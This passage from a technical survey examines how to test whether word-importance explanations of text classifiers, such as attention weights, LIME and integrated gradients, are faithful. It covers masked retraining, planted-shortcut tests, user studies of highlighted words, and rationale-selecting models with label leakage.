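One remedy is to retrain the classifier on texts without the words that the explanation method ranks as important, so that such texts are no longer unfamiliar. If accuracy then falls further than it does with random words masked, the method has found words that matter. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) used a version of this test that masks words in several rounds. They tested four importance measures on eight datasets, with recurrent networks and RoBERTa, and found that a measure's faithfulness depends on both the model and the task.

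The rounds are necessary because several phrases in a text can indicate the same label. Suppose the original classifier relies on "dull" and ignores "not good". After "dull" is masked, a retrained classifier can learn to use "not good" and be just as accurate, so "dull" seems not to matter. Recalculating the importance scores and masking more words would remove "not good" in a later round.

But as Hsia and colleagues point out, the retrained classifier is not the one that made the decision. Zhou, Booth and colleagues add in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) that retraining can make a correct explanation look wrong if the new classifier reaches the same accuracy using different words. Retraining also gives one result for a whole dataset, so it can't check a five-word list for a single review.

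### Training with masked texts

Hase and colleagues instead train the classifier on incomplete texts as well as whole ones, adding a copy of each training text that has the same label but keeps only 5% to 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on whole texts fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words improved by up to 22.9 points.

Comprehensiveness was often much lower with these classifiers. LIME's score fell from 0.52 to 0.36 on BoolQ and from 0.34 to 0.22 on FEVER. This suggests that unfamiliar fragments had inflated the ordinary classifiers' scores, although the new classifiers may also depend less on any few words. LIME stayed ahead of integrated gradients on all five datasets in the main comparison, so unfamiliar fragments don't seem to explain its lead. The bias towards LIME could still explain part of the lead, because Hase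 and colleagues removed words the same way in LIME and in the test. They did not test attention.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) adds two safeguards to masked training. The first is to recalculate the token ranking after masking each further share of the tokens, such as 10%. The second is to check at each step that the masked text still resembles the training data. An explanation method counts as faithful only if masking the tokens it ranks highest hurts the classifier's performance more than masking random tokens.

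Masked training helps people who can train their own classifier, but it can't validate explanations of one already in use. It may also teach the classifier to guess from words that carry no opinion, because a copy of the example sentence that keeps only "the" and "was" still has the label "negative". Hsia and colleagues object more generally that making fragments familiar removes an obvious flaw but doesn't show that the scores measure faithfulness.

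A related proposal, EVAL-X, judges rationales with a separate classifier trained on masked texts. Hsia and colleagues gave this classifier ten-word lists chosen using only the predicted class and word counts from the training data. It still recovered the correct class 83.7% of the time, so a rationale can score well on this test without reflecting how the original classifier used the text.

### Removing words by degrees

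The "soft" scores mentioned earlier alter the text less abruptly by keeping each word with a probability equal to its importance score. Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this can reward a method merely for giving higher importance scores.

Suppose one method scores three words 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.64, 0.36 and 0.04. The order is the same, but the soft version of sufficiency keeps 1.6 words on average for the first method and 1.04 for the second. The first may score better just because more of the text remains. Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words:

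(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words, sᵢ is the importance score of word i, π is the share to keep, and α is the power. With α = 0.5, the second method's scores become 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, so the two methods tie, as they should.

In tests on Llama and Mistral language models, no method consistently scored best on the corrected version of sufficiency. The correction makes comparisons fairer, but the classifier still has to process texts with missing words.

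### Planting the answer

A different approach is to train a classifier whose reasons are known. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) added artificial examples to three datasets so that special tokens determined the class. The simplest shortcut was a single token. In another, the token determined the class only if a second special token was present, and in a third, the order of two tokens did.

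They then checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcuts. On new examples with the special tokens, these classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data were right half the time, no better than chance. The special tokens must therefore have driven the decisions, and a faithful method should rank them first.

Bastings and colleagues tested LIME, three families of gradient methods and random rankings, but not attention. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method put in the top one or two places for BERT, as a range over the three datasets. Both versions of LIME used 3,000 altered texts.

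| Method | Single token | Token that needs another | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME, unknown-word placeholder | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LIME, deletion | 0.94–1.00 | 0.59–0.78 | 0.58–0.74 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |

LIME nearly always found a single planted token but often missed one of a pair. On long film reviews, readers would have had to go down to about 97th place on average in the ranking from LIME's placeholder version to find both tokens of the second shortcut, so a five-word list could omit one of the two tokens behind a decision. The best method also depended on the classifier. Gradient size worked very well for BERT, but for the recurrent network it found only about half the tokens in the two-token shortcuts.

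Tests with planted answers also give some support to the suspicion that deletion scores exaggerate LIME's lead. Zhou and Shah planted sentences such as "This is a great movie!" in texts with randomly assigned labels. When both classes had planted sentences, LIME put 72% of the planted words at the top and simple gradients put 70% there. Yet on ordinary texts, LIME's comprehensiveness was more than twice that of gradients. But when only a single word was planted, LIME found it every time, while gradients found it in 91% or 51% of cases, depending on whether both classes had planted words.

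To test attention, Zhou, Booth and colleagues assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. A recurrent classifier reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than an even share. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The share of attention on those articles varied greatly between training runs, and in some runs articles that carried no information also received more than an even share.

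The mixing described earlier may explain this, since the vectors of neighbouring words can carry information about an article. Even so, a reader who saw only the words with the highest weights would probably miss the classifier's real reason. These results are stronger evidence against attention than a low deletion score, because they don't require running the classifier on fragments. But they come from one recurrent design and don't show how attention in BERT would perform.

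A method that passes a planted test can find that kind of shortcut in that kind of classifier, but its list for an ordinary review may still be wrong. LIME's results on single tokens and pairs show that success on one shortcut can be a poor predictor of success on another.

### Judging a reported score

Deletion scores remain in use despite these objections. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), which explains a classifier that detects dementia from language, masks the highest-scoring tokens and records how far the predicted probability falls. It also reports how far the probability rises when the tokens are put back. If no other tokens are masked, putting these back restores the original text, so the rise equals the fall and adds no evidence.

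A reader can check a reported score in four steps:

1. Compare it with the score for random words. In the running example, deleting the other five words leaves "plot dull acting not good" and lowers the probability by only 0.04, compared with 0.37 for the attention words. Both fragments are strange, so strangeness alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A proper baseline averages over many random lists. It can also expose a faulty score: on one measure that Zhou and Shah tested, random rankings beat every real method.

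2. Look at several values of k, including the number of words that users will see. Large deletions leave the strangest texts, so a lead that appears only when half the words are missing is weak evidence for a five-word list.

3. Repeat the test with natural replacements. Changing "dull" to "modern" keeps the sentence grammatical, but any single replacement may carry an opinion of its own, so it is better to average over several. If LIME beats attention with deletions, masks and natural replacements, its lead is less likely to come from one kind of edit.

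4. Ask for at least one test with a known answer. Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend trying an explanation method on classifiers that must use known features before applying it to the real one. If retraining is impossible, the user can at least check the scoring procedure. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this for features inside a language model, using sentences with exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words and deleting that word. A classifier's output should shift in a predictable direction. If it does but the scoring procedure fails to detect the word's importance, a low score on ordinary texts may be the fault of the test rather than the explanation.

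## How people use the highlighted words

A faithful list of five words can still be of little use to its reader. Researchers have therefore tested whether highlighted words help people find a faulty classifier, predict a classifier's output or label texts with a classifier's help, and the results depend heavily on the task.

### Finding a bad classifier

The newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" and other header words looked accurate because the test posts had the same headers as the training posts. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) report in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* that "posting" occurred in almost 20% of the test posts but in only two of those about Christianity.

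Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity to test the classifier on other texts. They also trained a cleaned version of the classifier after removing by hand many of the words that would not be informative in other texts.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

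Someone choosing by test accuracy would pick the original classifier, which did only slightly better than guessing on the web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts, and asked them which of the two classifiers would work better in the real world. Each person saw six posts, with six-word explanations from the two classifiers side by side. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that removes words until the prediction changes, and the posts were either random or specially selected, which made four settings with 100 people each.

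The selection procedure looks for posts whose explanations cover many important words without repeating them. It calculates the importance of word j as

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

where Wᵢⱼ is the word's LIME coefficient in the explanation of post i. A word with a coefficient of 0.2 in 45 explanations has an importance of √9 = 3, while a word with 0.25 in a single explanation has 0.5. The procedure then adds one post at a time, always the one whose explanation adds the most importance from words not yet covered. Once it has picked a post with "Posting" in the explanation, a second such post gains nothing from that word.

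When people saw LIME explanations for selected posts, 89% chose the better classifier, according to a summary of the work by Ribeiro and colleagues. Most people also chose correctly in the other settings, but selecting the posts helped a lot, and LIME did better than the simpler method whether the posts were random or selected. No group saw the posts without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have noticed the headers anyway. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a newsgroup classifier's mistakes and still missed the problem, which suggests the explanations mattered.

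In a follow-up, people tried to repair the original classifier by marking words that it should not use. They saw ten posts with ten highlighted words in each. Ten people did the first round, producing ten retrained classifiers. Five new people then worked on each of these, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which gave 250 classifiers after three rounds. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the participants had never seen those pages and judged the words only by their meaning. With selected posts, each sequence of three participants removed about 200 words, and at least half of the participants agreed on 174 of them.

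LIME also helped people find a fault in an image classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained the classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from looking at the same pictures twice.

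These faults were easy to recognise once LIME had highlighted the words. "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with religion. The newsgroup classifier also suited LIME because it used single words without regard to their order. It would be harder to notice that a film-review classifier depended too much on "plot", because readers expect to see that word in a review.

### Testing a suspicion by editing texts

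People looking for faults can check the list of highlighted words by changing the text and running the classifier again. They can do this with names, for example. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the newsgroup classifier picked up the names of frequent posters even without the headers.

Suppose an auditor sees the surname "Fenwick" in the explanation of a post the classifier labelled as atheism. She collects 50 posts that contain the name and have the same label, replaces every "Fenwick" with "Holloway", and runs the classifier again. The label changes to Christianity in 14 posts, or 28%. For comparison, she replaces a different name in each of the same 50 posts, and only one label changes. The name clearly affects some decisions. Based on this sample, the share of similar posts that would change label is probably between 17% and 42%.

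The whole test takes 150 runs of the classifier, including the original posts, compared with 5,000 for a single LIME explanation at the default setting. The edited posts also remain grammatical, unlike most texts with words deleted. But the auditor has to choose the replacement name carefully. "Luther" would be a poor choice because it could push the classifier towards Christianity. Repeating the test with several names is safer.

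If no labels had changed, the true rate of label changes would probably be below 6%, but the classifier might still use the name. The predicted probability of atheism could have fallen from 0.99 to 0.70 without changing the label, so the auditor should record probabilities too. The name might also affect the prediction only in combination with another word.

The result of the swap doesn't depend on whether the original explanation was faithful. If attention or LIME had listed "Fenwick" by mistake, the test would probably have shown little effect, and the auditor would have lost a few minutes. An unfaithful list is more harmful when it leaves out the real cause, because she then has no reason to test that cause. A suspicious word in the list is therefore a good reason to investigate, but finding none is only weak evidence that the classifier is sound.

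*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can use highlighted words to make edits that change a classifier's decision. The 173 participants worked with classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. For each review, they guessed the classifier's label, then had three minutes to change the label by editing the text, without altering what the review conveyed about the stay. They practised on 20 reviews and took a test on ten others. Highlights appeared only during practice, after the guess, and changed as participants edited.

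One group saw LIME's highlights for a BERT classifier, and another saw highlights from integrated gradients. Two more groups saw highlights from a linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT on about 13,700 additional reviews. One of these two groups also received a list of the 20 words that the linear model associated most strongly with each class. The table shows how often participants managed to change BERT's label.

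| Help during practice | Labels changed in practice | Labels changed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Linear imitation | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Linear imitation and word list | 40.6% | 31.6% |

LIME didn't help, even while its highlights were on the screen. Its difference from no help is small enough to be chance, while the gain from the linear imitation with the word list is too large for that. Participants did pay attention to LIME, since when their first edit replaced a word, they chose one of the top fifth of highlighted words 67% of the time. But these edits lowered the classifier's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the linear imitation did.

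The word list probably helped because it described how the classifier behaved across many reviews, whereas a LIME explanation covers only one. Someone testing a BERT classifier may therefore do better to combine words from many explanations, or to train a linear model to imitate it, than to study one five-word list. The fault was also much less obvious than in the newsgroup experiment, because people identify fake reviews correctly only about 60% of the time and so have little idea which words should matter.

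### Predicting the classifier's output

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict what it will do. In the hotel-review experiment, participants guessed BERT's label correctly 57.1% of the time without explanations and 56.4% with LIME, and no other type of explanation produced a clear improvement. Arora and colleagues report a similar result from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal, where none of five types of explanation definitely helped people predict a text classifier's output on new texts.

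Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer (2024) had a more favourable result in *Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI*. They trained BERT to recognise counter-speech, meaning replies that oppose hateful messages, among YouTube comments. They compared LIME, integrated gradients and GlobEnc, a form of attention rollout that also accounts for vector lengths and other parts of each layer. Participants first guessed the classifier's label for five comments from the text alone, then guessed again with each method's highlights, without knowing which method had produced them.

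Participants' accuracy was 12.9 percentage points higher with highlights from LIME or GlobEnc than without highlights, and 15.8 points higher with highlights from integrated gradients. But highlights made them less confident in their answers, and integrated gradients did so the most. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their confidence at 3.6 without highlights, 3.5 with GlobEnc, 3.0 with LIME and 2.7 with integrated gradients.

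The gain in accuracy has several possible causes. Participants saw the same five comments each time and always began without highlights, so they had more time to think about the later guesses. Highlights can reveal the answer if their colours show which class a word supports. Arora and colleagues avoided this by hiding the highlights until after the guess, which may be why they found no benefit. The classifier had labelled all five comments correctly, so participants could do well by recognising counter-speech. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether highlights help people predict the classifier's mistakes.

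Böck and colleagues also asked participants to rate the three methods on another five comments, this time with both the true and the predicted labels visible. LIME's explanations had the highest average ratings for being understandable, sufficient, trustworthy, satisfying and helpful. Its averages ranged from 2.7 to 3.4, compared with 2.5 to 3.0 for integrated gradients and 2.0 to 2.8 for GlobEnc. Only its lead over integrated gradients on satisfaction was small enough to be due to chance. But integrated gradients had helped participants slightly more with their guesses, so high ratings are not a reliable sign that an explanation is useful.

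### Deciding with the classifier's help

A moderator deciding what to do with a post needs to know when to disagree with the classifier's label. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a person as over-relying on the AI if they start with the right answer, receive wrong advice and change their mind. To measure this, researchers have to record the person's answer before showing the advice.

In an invented example, a moderator labels 100 posts alone and then sees the classifier's labels. The classifier corrects 20 of the moderator's errors but mislabels ten posts that the moderator got right. Without highlights, the moderator accepts 12 of the corrections and three of the mistakes, a net gain of nine correct labels. With highlights, the moderator accepts 15 corrections and six mistakes. The net gain is still nine, but over-reliance, measured by the number of mistakes accepted, has doubled.

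*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether LIME's highlights help people judge reviews more accurately. About 100 people in each group judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, and other groups did the same with book reviews. The classifier, a RoBERTa model, classified about 84% of the reviews correctly. Participants earned a bonus for exceeding 90%, which they couldn't do by copying the classifier. On beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate. Those who saw the classifier's label and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw LIME's highlights for the predicted class reached 88%, so the highlights didn't improve accuracy.

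Highlights did not improve people's overall accuracy on the beer reviews because they raised it when the classifier was right and lowered it when the classifier was wrong. On book reviews, they raised accuracy by 5% when the classifier was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that its mistakes on book reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to distrust it. Highlights can therefore make people accept wrong advice, but don't always. Each group had only eight wrong labels, and participants saw the advice before answering, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance in the strict sense.

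Another version highlighted words for both classes when the classifier was less confident. People agreed with the classifier less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy didn't clearly improve.

Bansal and colleagues also tested highlights that had no connection to the classifier's reasons. One of the researchers hand-picked a short, convincing phrase for each class. On beer reviews, 53% of participants found these highlights useful, compared with 38% for LIME's, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

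This is why a plausible but unfaithful list is risky when someone has to make a decision. Suppose the film-review classifier that depends on "plot" labels "the plot sounds dull but the film is not" as negative. A moderator who saw "plot" at the top of the list would have a reason to doubt the label, but seeing "dull" and "not" there would make the mistake easier to accept. An auditor would go on to edit the text, but a moderator with hundreds of posts to review will usually act on the label immediately.

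Some people also read the highlights instead of the full text. In the written comments that Bansal and colleagues analysed, 29 participants said the highlights helped them get through the text faster, while 17 said they used them to check the classifier's reasoning. Someone who reads only the highlighted words may miss the part of the review that contradicts the label.

Even random highlights can change people's decisions. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a linear classifier, and highlighted words according to the classifier's weights. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed the data in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025). They found that adding real highlights to the classifier's prediction raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and adding random ones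 raised it by 7. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the choice of words may have mattered little. Random highlights probably helped because any highlighting made the prediction more persuasive. The classifier was 87% accurate and people alone only 51%, so people became more accurate by following it more often.

Guo and colleagues also explain that highlights can help only if people miss something in the text. A program computes the highlights from the text and the prediction, so an ideal reader with both could work out everything they contain. People are poor at spotting fake reviews, which leaves room for help, but they are already good at judging sentiment. In the data from Bansal and colleagues, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend first testing how well people do without explanations. They also cite a review of 370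 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found no significant improvement from adding explanations.

Recent studies of other kinds of help also report mixed results. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged whether tutors had praised students appropriately. Highlights combined with written reasons improved their decisions modestly, but participants took longer with the AI's help, and novices consistently followed it. Professional moderators may behave differently. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), Calabrese, Neves and colleagues found that social-media moderators often ignored generic explanations, which had no effect on their speed. Structured explanations reduced their decision time by 7.4%, though this doesn't show that their decisions improved.

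People may benefit more from arguments against their own view than from support for the classifier's label. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) describes an experiment in which people received supportive, neutral or argumentative written feedback. The benefit depended on the type of feedback and on how actively people engaged with it.

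Bansal and colleagues suggest showing the classifier's answer only after the person has given their own, or explaining it only when the two answers differ. This would make it harder to accept a label without thinking, and an employer could measure over-reliance. But moderators would lose much of the time that a classifier saves them.

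## Changing the classifier so that it supplies its own rationale

Attention weights and LIME are both used to explain classifiers that weren't designed to explain themselves. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that this is the wrong approach when decisions matter. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates most of what the first one does. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so an explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the classifier 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't rely on any of them.

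An imitation can also match the original model's predictions while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all, since it could be using age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She suggests calling imitations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

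This objection applies less to LIME, which deletes words itself instead of relying on the texts that people wrote. If "plot" often occurs alongside "dull" but the classifier ignores it, LIME's coefficient for "plot" should be close to 0. The objection applies more to the linear imitation of BERT in the hotel-review experiment, since Arora and colleagues fitted it to ordinary reviews.

How much the unavoidable errors matter depends on what the explanation is for, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue. Deleting "dull" and "and" does lower the running example's probability from 0.95 to 0.66, but this leaves out nearly everything about the classifier. An auditor who tests every suspicious word can tolerate a list that is sometimes wrong. A defendant who receives a list of reasons and has no access to the classifier needs something more reliable, and Rudin's argument is strongest in such cases.

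Rudin recommends models that people can read directly. For predicting rearrest, she reports that three rules about age and past crimes are as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. But her evidence mostly concerns data whose columns are meaningful on their own, such as age. Single words are less informative because their meaning depends on context, as when "good" follows "not". Many researchers working on text have therefore kept neural networks and changed either the training or the words the network receives. Both changes produce a new classifier, so neither can explain decisions an existing classifier has already made.

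### Training the classifier on human highlights

Mathew and colleagues used the human highlights in *HateXplain* as a target for the attention weights. They took mᵢ, the share of annotators who marked token i, and turned these shares into weights that add up to 1:

tᵢ = exp(mᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how much extra weight the target gives the highlighted tokens. Posts labelled normal have no highlights, so the target gives every token in such a post equal weight.

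In the earlier example, two of the three annotators marked each of "dull", "not" and "good", and one marked "acting". With τ = 1, the target is 0.15 for "dull" and 0.08 for an unmarked word, a small difference. With τ = 0.2, it is 0.29 for each of the first three words, 0.06 for "acting" and 0.01 for each unmarked word.

Training then minimises

loss = classification loss + λ × (−Σᵢ tᵢ ln αᵢ)

where αᵢ is the attention weight. The added term is smallest when the weights equal their targets. For BERT, Mathew and colleagues applied it to the classification token's row in the last layer. With the weights from the earlier BERT example, it would mainly push "not" up from 0.08 towards 0.29 and "plot" down from 0.10 towards 0.01. They set λ to 100 because this gave the best classification results, without optimising it for explanations.

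The table shows the effect on BERT. The three bias scores estimate how often the classifier ranks a toxic post (hateful or offensive) above a normal one. They combine results for ten communities and give extra weight to those with low scores.

| Measure | Labels only | Labels and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.698 |
| Bias score: both posts mention the community | 0.762 | 0.807 |
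| Bias score: only the normal post does | 0.709 | 0.745 |
| Bias score: only the toxic post does | 0.757 | 0.763 |
| Attention's token F1 | 0.497 | 0.411 |
| Attention's AUPRC | 0.778 | 0.626 |
| Attention's sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | 0.160 |

The gain in accuracy is about 15 more correct labels in a test set of roughly 1,900 posts, which could be chance. Two of the bias scores improved more clearly, but BERT's attention became a worse explanation. In the recurrent network, the same method raised AUPRC from 0.643 to 0.841, so the added loss can improve agreement with people.

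Even a perfect match wouldn't show that BERT relied on the highlighted words, because the added loss controls only the last layer's attention weights, not how earlier layers mix information between words.

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, leave attention alone and train the classifier's output instead. For each training text, they run the classifier on the human rationale by itself and on a few random selections of words from the same text. The added loss is

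−ln( exp(s₀) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) )

where s₀ is the correct class's score for the human rationale, and the sum covers the rationale and the random selections. If "dull not good" scores 2 for the negative class and two random selections score 0.5 and 0, the loss is 0.31. If all three scored the same, it would be 1.10.

Resck and colleagues tried many ways of balancing this loss against the ordinary one, then explained the resulting classifiers with LIME. On *HateXplain* without the offensive posts, the DistilBERT model they selected was 0.80 percentage points less accurate than the original, while AUPRC rose by 1.11 points. A simpler classifier based on TF-IDF lost 9.35 points of accuracy and gained 6.96 points of AUPRC. On film reviews and tweets, accuracy changed by between −0.28 and +0.56 points, and AUPRC rose by 0.39 to 1.32. In most cases, accuracy changed little, but the explanations also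 became only slightly more plausible. Resck and colleagues chose the models using test results, which probably makes the trade-offs look slightly better than they are.

Sufficiency also improved in most cases, by up to 0.40. This is weak evidence that the explanations became more faithful, because training had exposed the classifier to rationales without the surrounding text.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* opposes the pursuit of plausibility on ethical grounds. Resck and colleagues also answer this objection, arguing that they change the classifier's reasons and never train the explanation method to be convincing. Their answer depends on LIME being faithful, which they assume. If LIME incorrectly identifies what the classifier uses, a more convincing list doesn't show that the classifier's reasons have changed.

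Qureshi and colleagues added the loss λ × Σ rᵢ ln(rᵢ/eᵢ) to bring an explanation method's scores closer to the human highlights. Here, rᵢ is the human weight for a word and eᵢ is the method's weight for it. For fixed highlights, this sum differs only by a constant from the one Mathew and colleagues used, so it pushes the method's weights in the same direction. Qureshi and colleagues applied the loss only to posts labelled as harmful.

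Accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.80 on *HateXplain* and from 0.84 to 0.86 on BullySent when attention was the chosen method. But Qureshi and colleagues give no explanation scores for the classifier without the added loss, so their results can't show whether training with that loss improved the explanations.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found no support for the hypothesis that the sufficiency scores of human rationales predict whether training on those rationales will improve classification.

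### Selecting the words before classifying them

A stricter approach gives the classifier nothing but the rationale. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. The first reads the whole text and selects some of the words, and the second makes a prediction from those words alone. Training minimises

cost = prediction error + λ₁ × (selected words) + λ₂ × (switches)

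A switch is a change from an unselected word to a selected one or back, so the last term penalises scattered words more than phrases. In the running sentence, selecting "dull", "not" and "good" takes three words and three switches, while selecting "was not good" takes three words and one switch. If λ₂ is twice λ₁, as in their tests of word selection, the penalties are 9λ₁ and 5λ₁. Training would then push the first network towards "was not good" unless selecting "dull" improved the prediction enough to outweigh the larger penalty. The network learns without being shown the right words, by trying random selections and favouring those with a low cost.

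Lei and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews in which annotators had marked the sentences about each aspect of the beer. When the model predicted the appearance rating, 96.3% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% of the words with the highest weights in an attention model. For palate, the figures were 80.2% and 65.3%. The selected words were thus mostly relevant, but agreement with annotators only measures plausibility. The method's prediction error was close to that of the best network that read the full text.

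Training the two networks together is difficult, so Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, separated the steps. They first trained BERT on full texts and scored each word, for example by the classification token's attention in the second-to-last layer. They then trained a new BERT classifier on only the highest-scoring words. LIME's scores would also work. The scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the new one makes the decision.

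The table shows the F1 scores that Jain and colleagues report, including those for their BERT-based version of joint training.

| Dataset | Share kept | Average tokens kept | Full text | Attention, then new classifier | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| AG News | 20% | 6 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Evidence Inference, abstracts only | 10% | 35 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
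| Film reviews | 30% | 218 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 59 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Selecting words by attention lowered scores by 1 to 9 points. The drop was smallest on film reviews, but the rationale there was more than 200 tokens long. A five-word rationale would probably lower scores much more. Joint training also depended heavily on the random seed, with scores on SST ranging from 0.47 to 0.84, while training in separate steps gave scores between 0.80 and 0.82.

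Newer methods still lose accuracy in some settings. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested improved methods in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. One method's accuracy on the appearance of beers was 84.6% when it kept about 10% of the text, 88.7% when it kept 20% and 89.7% when it kept 30%. On aroma, its accuracy was 86.9%, 89.7% and 83.2%, so keeping more words doesn't always help.

### What the selection guarantees

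DeYoung and colleagues describe such rationales as faithful by construction. This means the second classifier received only the selected words. If "plot" is not among them, the second classifier cannot have used it.

However, the first network reads the whole text, so its selection can depend on words it leaves out. Suppose it has learned that "plot" usually means a negative review, and it selects "dull" whenever "plot" is present. The second classifier then decides from "dull" alone, although "plot" determined the result. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* calls this a dominant selector. Liu and colleagues say the method guarantees that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction, which is too strong a claim for the two networks together. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot readily show why it selected particular words, and that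 they don't clearly understand how the second classifier uses them.

The position of the selected word can even reveal the class. The first network could select the first word of every positive review and the second word of every negative one, and the second classifier could then predict the class from the position alone. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many input positions as classes, the best solution for jointly trained networks with a length penalty selects at most one input position.

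*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) calls this "label leakage", and uses "feature leakage" for selections that reveal something about the inputs they leave out. It describes a network that was supposed to select the important parts of a digit image but encoded its guess of the digit in the selection.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* looked for similar signs in text classifiers by predicting their decisions from only the positions of the selected words. On IMDB reviews, where guessing gives 50%, the predictions were correct 69.1% of the time for the method of Lei and colleagues and 54.2% for that of Jain and colleagues. On reviews of electronics, the figures were 60.8% and 58.4%. Training the networks separately seems to reduce the leak without removing it. The test doesn't prove that the second classifier used the positions,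 which could also predict its decisions without a leak, for example if reviewers tend to put complaints at the end.

Liu and colleagues show how joint training can create a false clue that was not in the data. In one positive beer review, the first network selected only a full stop. If it does this for positive reviews but not for negative ones, the second network, the classifier, learns to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, and training then rewards the first network for continuing to select full stops.

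In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the second classifier on arbitrary selections of 10% of each text. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while a classifier trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same selections. The second classifier did not generalise well to new reviews, so it may have partly memorised the training data.

In a second, more convincing experiment, Liu and colleagues trained an attacker, a third network that selects words from a review to make the classifier predict the opposite class. The attacker succeeded very often. When they also trained the classifier to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative, its success rate fell to about 50%. With 10% of the text kept, this training raised accuracy on beer appearance from 79.7% to 82.8%, and the F1 for overlap with human highlights from 48.8 to 57.8.

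*Hide&Seek* (2026) addresses another source of leaks. Many methods replace the unselected inputs with a fixed value such as zero, and jointly trained networks can use that value to pass on information. *Hide&Seek* uses random replacements instead. In theory, this rules out leaks if the replacements are drawn from the right distribution given the selected inputs, but the method draws each replacement independently, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

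*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* proposes changing the order so that the classifier first decides from the full text. A selector then picks words that support the decision, and the classifier must reach the same decision from those words alone. This doesn't reduce accuracy, and it presents the words only as evidence for the decision. But the check again runs the classifier on fragments, which has the problems described earlier.

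### Asking a language model for its highlights

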